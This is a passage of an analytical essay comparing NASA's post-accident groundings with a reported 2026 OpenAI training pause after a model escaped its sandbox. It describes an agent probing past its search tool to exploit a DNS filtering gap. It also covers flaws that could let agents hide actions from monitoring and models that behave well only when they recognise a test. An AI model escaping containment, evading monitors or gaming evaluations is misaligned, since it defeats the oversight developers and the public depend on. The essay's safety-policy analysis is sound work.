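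A pause of fixed length is easy to check, the company can roughly estimate its cost, and a rival considering joining knows what it would be agreeing to. But the length isn't tied to the fault. A company could do nothing for six months and restart with the same hole in its sandbox, or it could close the hole in a week and then sit idle until the pause ended.

The length of NASA's delay depended on the repairs. The agency chose the January launch date only after the review board had reported and managers knew what they had to rebuild. If the new oxygen tanks had failed their checks, NASA would presumably have postponed the launch again.

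Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made a similar argument about the pause OpenAI announced in August 2026. According to Axios, Toner wrote that pacing AI means companies taking as long as they need to reach a reasonable standard of safety, voluntarily or under compulsion, rather than waiting for a fixed period. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as hoping for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established".

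The approach's weakness is that nobody has agreed on the bars. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means" when people call for pacing, and warns that politicians will reach for a flawed version unless someone works out a better one. Market pressure, which has nothing to do with safety, could also affect the timing. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts would depend on it and on how hard it is to verify alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match its developers' intentions.

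In September OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It didn't specify which safeguards, and only OpenAI had to be confident. Paine's promise in 1970 also depended on his own confidence. But he had said that NASA would first carry out nine published recommendations, and a congressman could ask about each one.

A restart condition can also be so demanding that the pause never ends. One commenter on *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* responds to the question of how anyone would know it was safe to stop pausing by saying that the same question applies to carrying on. That is fair, since a company that keeps training more powerful models also needs some reason to think that doing so is safe. The commenter also considers the possibility that alignment research cannot advance without more capable models. In that case, companies could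 pause, find that the research had stalled, and then resume slowly. The restart condition would then be that the pause had stopped being useful.

How demanding the condition for ending a pause should be depends on what the pause is for. In September OpenAI needed to keep its research models off the internet, which engineers could plausibly manage in days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers the much bigger job of making the risk from superintelligent AI very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align such a system with high confidence. Apollo's timetable is no guide to how long that job would take, because NASA's engineers already knew how to keep bare wires and motors out of oxygen and only had to build a tank that did so.

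### The two pauses day by day

The table counts days from the burst oxygen tank on 13 April 1970 and from the escape of OpenAI's research model on 20 September 2026.

| Day | Apollo 13 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The tank bursts, and the public hears about it almost at once | A model reaches the internet during training |
| 4 | NASA appoints the review board | |
| 5 | | OpenAI tells the public |
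| 11 | | Training resumes |
| 33 | | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |
| 63 | The board publishes its report | |
| 78 | NASA announces the new launch date | |
| 293 | Apollo 14 launches | |

On the same timeline, OpenAI's pause would have ended before NASA's board had been at work for two weeks. The order of events differed even more than the speed. NASA published the board's report 230 days before Apollo 14 launched, while OpenAI published its detailed account 22 days after training restarted.

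During those 230 days, Congress, the safety panel and anyone else who doubted the repair could object while NASA could still change it. OpenAI, by contrast, had been training its models again for three weeks before readers could study its reasons for restarting.

OpenAI had already disclosed some of this in its notice on day 5, which described the escape and, according to 北京商报, said that engineers had blocked the route in two independent layers of defence. The October account added the tests OpenAI had used to look for other routes. Publishing those results earlier could have helped attackers, because one test had revealed a flaw in software that many other organisations use. That is a good reason to keep the flaw secret until a fix is available, but OpenAI could still have shown its evidence to an outside assessor before the restart.

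Some dates in the table are less certain than they look. The Reuters item published by KSL dates OpenAI's incident to 2 September, but TechSpot and 北京商报 both give 20 September, so the Reuters date is probably missing a zero. If 2 September were correct, training would have resumed on day 29 and the detailed account would have followed on day 51, still 22 days after the restart.

Day 11 is also counted from the incident, so the pause itself may have been shorter. If Condon is right that OpenAI did not decide to pause until 25 September, training stopped for only six days.

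### Adjusting for speed

Comparing 293 days with 11 is a little unfair to OpenAI, because AI companies work to much shorter schedules than NASA did. Dividing each figure by the normal time between launches or releases would help adjust for this.

Apollo 13 launched 148 days after Apollo 12, so NASA's 293-day stop was about twice the normal interval between launches. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly 75 days later; *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed the second model among OpenAI's new ones on 19 November. OpenAI's 11-day stop was about 0.15 of the interval between its two releases. NASA's stop was almost 27 times as long as OpenAI's in days, and about 13 times as long relative to these intervals.

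Another adjustment accounts for how far rivals would get during the same pause. In November 2026, METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Period | Days | Share of the normal interval | Doublings by rivals who continue |
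|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 13 accident to Apollo 14 launch | 293 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Apollo 14's slip from its December target | 59 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's incident to its restart | 11 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

After 2.7 doublings, rivals' models could handle tasks more than six times as long as at the start. The increase would be about 45 percent after 59 days and about 7 percent after 11 days. A company that paused alone for as long as NASA went between flights could therefore fall far behind, while a pause like OpenAI's would set it back very little.

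Dividing a pause by the normal interval gives a result that depends heavily on which interval is used. NASA's 293 days equal 2.0 intervals, but only 1.6 if the interval is the six-month gap it planned, having already decided to fly only twice a year. OpenAI's 75-day interval includes the pause itself. If the company had released GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September instead of holding it back, the interval would have been 25 days and the pause would have taken up 0.44 of it.

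The 59-day slip is the fairer figure to compare with a pause in training, although it leaves out the delay NASA had already accepted when it chose the December target. The slip gives NASA a ratio of 0.4, which is less than three times OpenAI's 0.15 and slightly below the 0.44. Critics and defenders of OpenAI could each choose a ratio that supports their view, so the scaled figures do not show that 11 days was too short.

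The doubling figure also depends on the assumptions that every rival continues, the trend holds, and the paused company makes no progress. The last assumption is unrealistic, since OpenAI kept other research and product work going during its summer pause. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous or profitable.

Leicht calls it a "blunder" to halt AI progress and then resume it in a worse position. The figures support that fairly well for a nine-month stop by one company, but not for an 11-day stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for accepting some delay, saying that companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. By that argument, a pause is worthwhile only if the company uses the time to fix or learn something.

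### What OpenAI tested before it restarted

During its 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to Reuters. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which engineers fixed before training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI also barred internet access during the training of frontier models. KSL reports that the company has started searching its research systems for other ways a model could escape.

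One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. An attacker could send it malicious data and run their own code on the receiving system. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, so the latest official version still had the flaw. A sandbox depends on parts made by other people, just as the oxygen tank depended on a supplier's switches.

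NASA's equivalent was the qualification test, in which engineers test a sample of a new part under conditions at least as harsh as those it will face in use. If a tank holds its pressure and its wiring survives, other tanks built to the same drawings should perform similarly. Another engineer can repeat the test a year later and expect the same result, because an oxygen tank has no ability to seek out weaknesses in its design.

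An AI agent may well search for a way out of its sandbox if that would help it finish a task, so the result of an attack test depends on which agent is attacking. OpenAI's tests showed which flaws the agents in those tests could find in the time they had. A more capable model might find others, so a sandbox that passed in October could fail in December even if nobody changed it. OpenAI is right to keep testing, because its existing evidence gets weaker each time it trains a better model.

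The flaws the agents found are good evidence that the tests were serious, but they don't show how many flaws remain. A more convincing restart condition would be that several rounds of attack by the strongest available models find nothing new. OpenAI's security upgrades after the Hugging Face break-in had already failed to prevent the escape in September.

The day before OpenAI published its account, METR and Redwood Research reported flaws they had found in its internal system during a separate review earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Although their review did not test the September repairs, it is relevant to the restart because OpenAI relies on the same kind of monitoring to detect an escape.

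Removing internet access is probably the most dependable of OpenAI's changes. Monitors have to recognise an escape as it happens, whereas without a connection the model has one less thing to exploit, much as NASA took the fan motors out of the oxygen tank. But this protection applies only to training. Customers want AI agents that can use websites, so the finished model will eventually have an internet connection.

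### Repairing a sandbox and changing a model

Eleven days is a plausible length of time for repairing a sandbox. An engineer can rewrite a filter rule, send it to every machine within minutes and rerun the same attack that afternoon. The Apollo repair took longer because NASA's contractors had to design a tank, make its parts, weld it shut and test it before workers in Florida could install it and recheck the spacecraft around it.

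But a new filter rule changes only the model's surroundings. According to 北京商报, the agent that escaped in September first used the search tool it was given and then tried to reach a search engine directly. When that failed, it found the gap in the DNS filtering. Closing that gap would not have removed whatever made the agent keep trying, and the next agent could look for a different one.

OpenAI seems to have recognised this, since it abandoned the training run that produced the model and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task. That repair is much slower than changing a filter, and OpenAI will not know whether it worked until it has trained and tested the new model.

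Showing that a rare behaviour has become rarer takes many test runs. In Anthropic's review, Claude gained unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. To be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen below that, a company would need roughly 70,000 runs in a row without misbehaviour. This is because, if the chance of misbehaviour in each run is p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3 divided by p.

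AI developers can get far better evidence about rare failures than Apollo's engineers could, because they can do 70,000 test runs and NASA could never have flown that many missions. But the calculation works only if the runs are independent, resemble real use, and do not look like tests to the model. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test could pass all 70,000 and still misbehave afterwards.

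A sensible restart policy would therefore set separate conditions for the sandbox and the model. Once engineers have closed a hole and tested the repair by attacking it, other models can resume work in the sandbox. The model that escaped should stay off until there is evidence about its own behaviour, or the company should discard it, as OpenAI chose to do.

### NASA's longer groundings

Apollo 13 led to the shortest of NASA's four best-known groundings after an accident. The other three followed accidents that killed the crew: the Apollo 1 fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967, and the breakups of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

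| Accident | Deaths | Main report | Next crewed flight of that programme | Days from report to flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1, 27 January 1967 | 3 | Day 68 | Day 623, 11 October 1968 | 555 |
| Apollo 13, 13 April 1970 | 0 | Day 63 | Day 293, 31 January 1971 | 230 |
| Challenger, 28 January 1986 | 7 | Day 129 | Day 975, 29 September 1988 | 846 |
| Columbia, 1 February 2003 | 7 | Day 206 | Day 906, 26 July 2005 | 700 |

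The investigations of Apollo 1 and Apollo 13 took almost the same time, so the difference in length between the two groundings came from the repairs that followed. Fixing the spacecraft after Apollo 1 was a much bigger job than making a new oxygen tank after Apollo 13. The Apollo 1 fire spread through a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch against the pressure inside. NASA had to redesign the hatch, replace much of what was in the cabin, protect the wiring, and change the gas mixture used in the cabin on the launch pad.

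The shuttle investigations also looked beyond the part that failed. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of Challenger's booster rockets, and investigators found serious faults in how managers had decided to launch. Columbia's investigators blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam that had come off the fuel tank and knocked a hole in the wing.

All three cases involved both deaths and wide-ranging findings, so it is hard to tell which lengthened the groundings more. The deaths probably made NASA and Congress more willing to wait. The repairs were also larger, which alone could explain much of the difference.

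The 623-day pause after the Apollo 1 fire applied only to crewed flights. NASA launched Apollo 4 without a crew on 9 November 1967, 286 days after the fire, and flew two more uncrewed missions before sending astronauts up on Apollo 7. An AI company can also resume in stages by restarting small training runs before large ones, as OpenAI did in August 2026 while its largest planned run stayed on hold.

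The Columbia investigation is the clearest example of published restart conditions. Its investigators made 29 recommendations and said NASA should carry out 15 of them before the next flight. In June 2005, an independent group concluded that NASA had not fully met three of the 15. NASA still launched Discovery the following month. A large piece of foam broke off the fuel tank during the launch but missed the shuttle, and NASA did not launch another shuttle until July 2006.

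After two and a half years on the ground, the shuttle still had a version of the fault that had destroyed Columbia. The length of the grounding was poor evidence that NASA had solved the problem, but everyone could see beforehand from the list of conditions which work was incomplete.

NASA never completely stopped foam from coming off. It reduced the amount and had crews inspect the shuttle's heat shield for damage in orbit. If training cannot reliably remove an AI model's tendency to escape, the company will likewise have to limit the damage from a fault it has not fixed. That can still be a reasonable basis for restarting, but the company should say that the fault remains instead of announcing that the problem is solved.

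### Apollo 1 and Challenger as models for AI

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* presents NASA's response to the Apollo 1 fire as an example for AI companies, and Challenger as a warning. It argues that NASA stopped after the fire despite intense competition, fixed the spacecraft, made it easier for staff to raise concerns, and reached the Moon because of this work. It criticises people in the industry who talk of needing an "AI Chernobyl", a disaster bad enough to bring proper regulation. It also argues that the company that solves independent testing will earn enough trust to offer systems that nobody else could.

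Apollo 1 is a better example than Apollo 13 of stopping during a race, and the essay is right to use it for that. But the essay oversimplifies the history. It says NASA "halted Apollo for twenty months", which overlooks the uncrewed flights during that time. It also says the Soviet Union did not stop after its failures, but the Soviet programme flew no crews for about 18 months after Vladimir Komarov's death.

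Apollo 8 contradicts the essay's further claim that NASA skipped no step on the way to the Moon and never changed a milestone to suit the schedule. NASA had planned to test the lunar module in Earth orbit on that flight. The module was late, so the agency sent the crew round the Moon without one and dropped a later test in high Earth orbit. The flight succeeded despite the risk, but a company that copied the real Apollo programme would have a precedent for rearranging its safety tests when one of them was delaying it.

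The comparison with Challenger is based on what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Because no shuttle had been lost, managers came to regard the erosion as an acceptable risk. The essay argues that Anthropic showed the same habit when it let Claude Opus 4.6 debug the software for its own evaluation under time pressure and described this as a risk it was monitoring.

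A short run of safe flights does not show that the risk is low. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. Even if the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79 percent, so the record could not show which estimate was right. A few AI releases without a disaster, or a few quiet weeks after a pause, are equally weak evidence of safety.

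The Anthropic example is weaker than the O-ring example. Engineers could see the damage to the rings and knew the joint was not supposed to work that way. Letting a model help test itself creates a conflict of interest, so an outsider should check the result. But the essay does not show that the model distorted anything.

The Hugging Face break-in is not a close match for Challenger either. Before Challenger's launch, engineers had warned managers at their own company and at one NASA centre that cold weather could make the O-rings fail. The OpenAI leaders who dealt with the July repair lacked information that other people had, as did the managers who cleared Apollo 13's tank.

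What a pause has to achieve depends on whether decision-makers knew about the warning. If they did not, the company needs better ways to pass warnings on, and it can test those with drills. If they knew and went ahead, better reporting will not help much, and somebody else may need the power to keep the activity stopped.

The essay proposes such a power, along with a legal minimum of 60 business days for outside evaluators to examine a frontier model. It notes that the EU's code of practice recommends at least 20. Sixty business days is 84 calendar days, longer than the 75 or so between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI could have had a successor ready before evaluators finished with the first model. Evaluators could avoid some of the delay by starting during training. A minimum that applied only to releases would also not have covered the restart on 1 October, which came after eight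 working days and involved models that OpenAI was still training.
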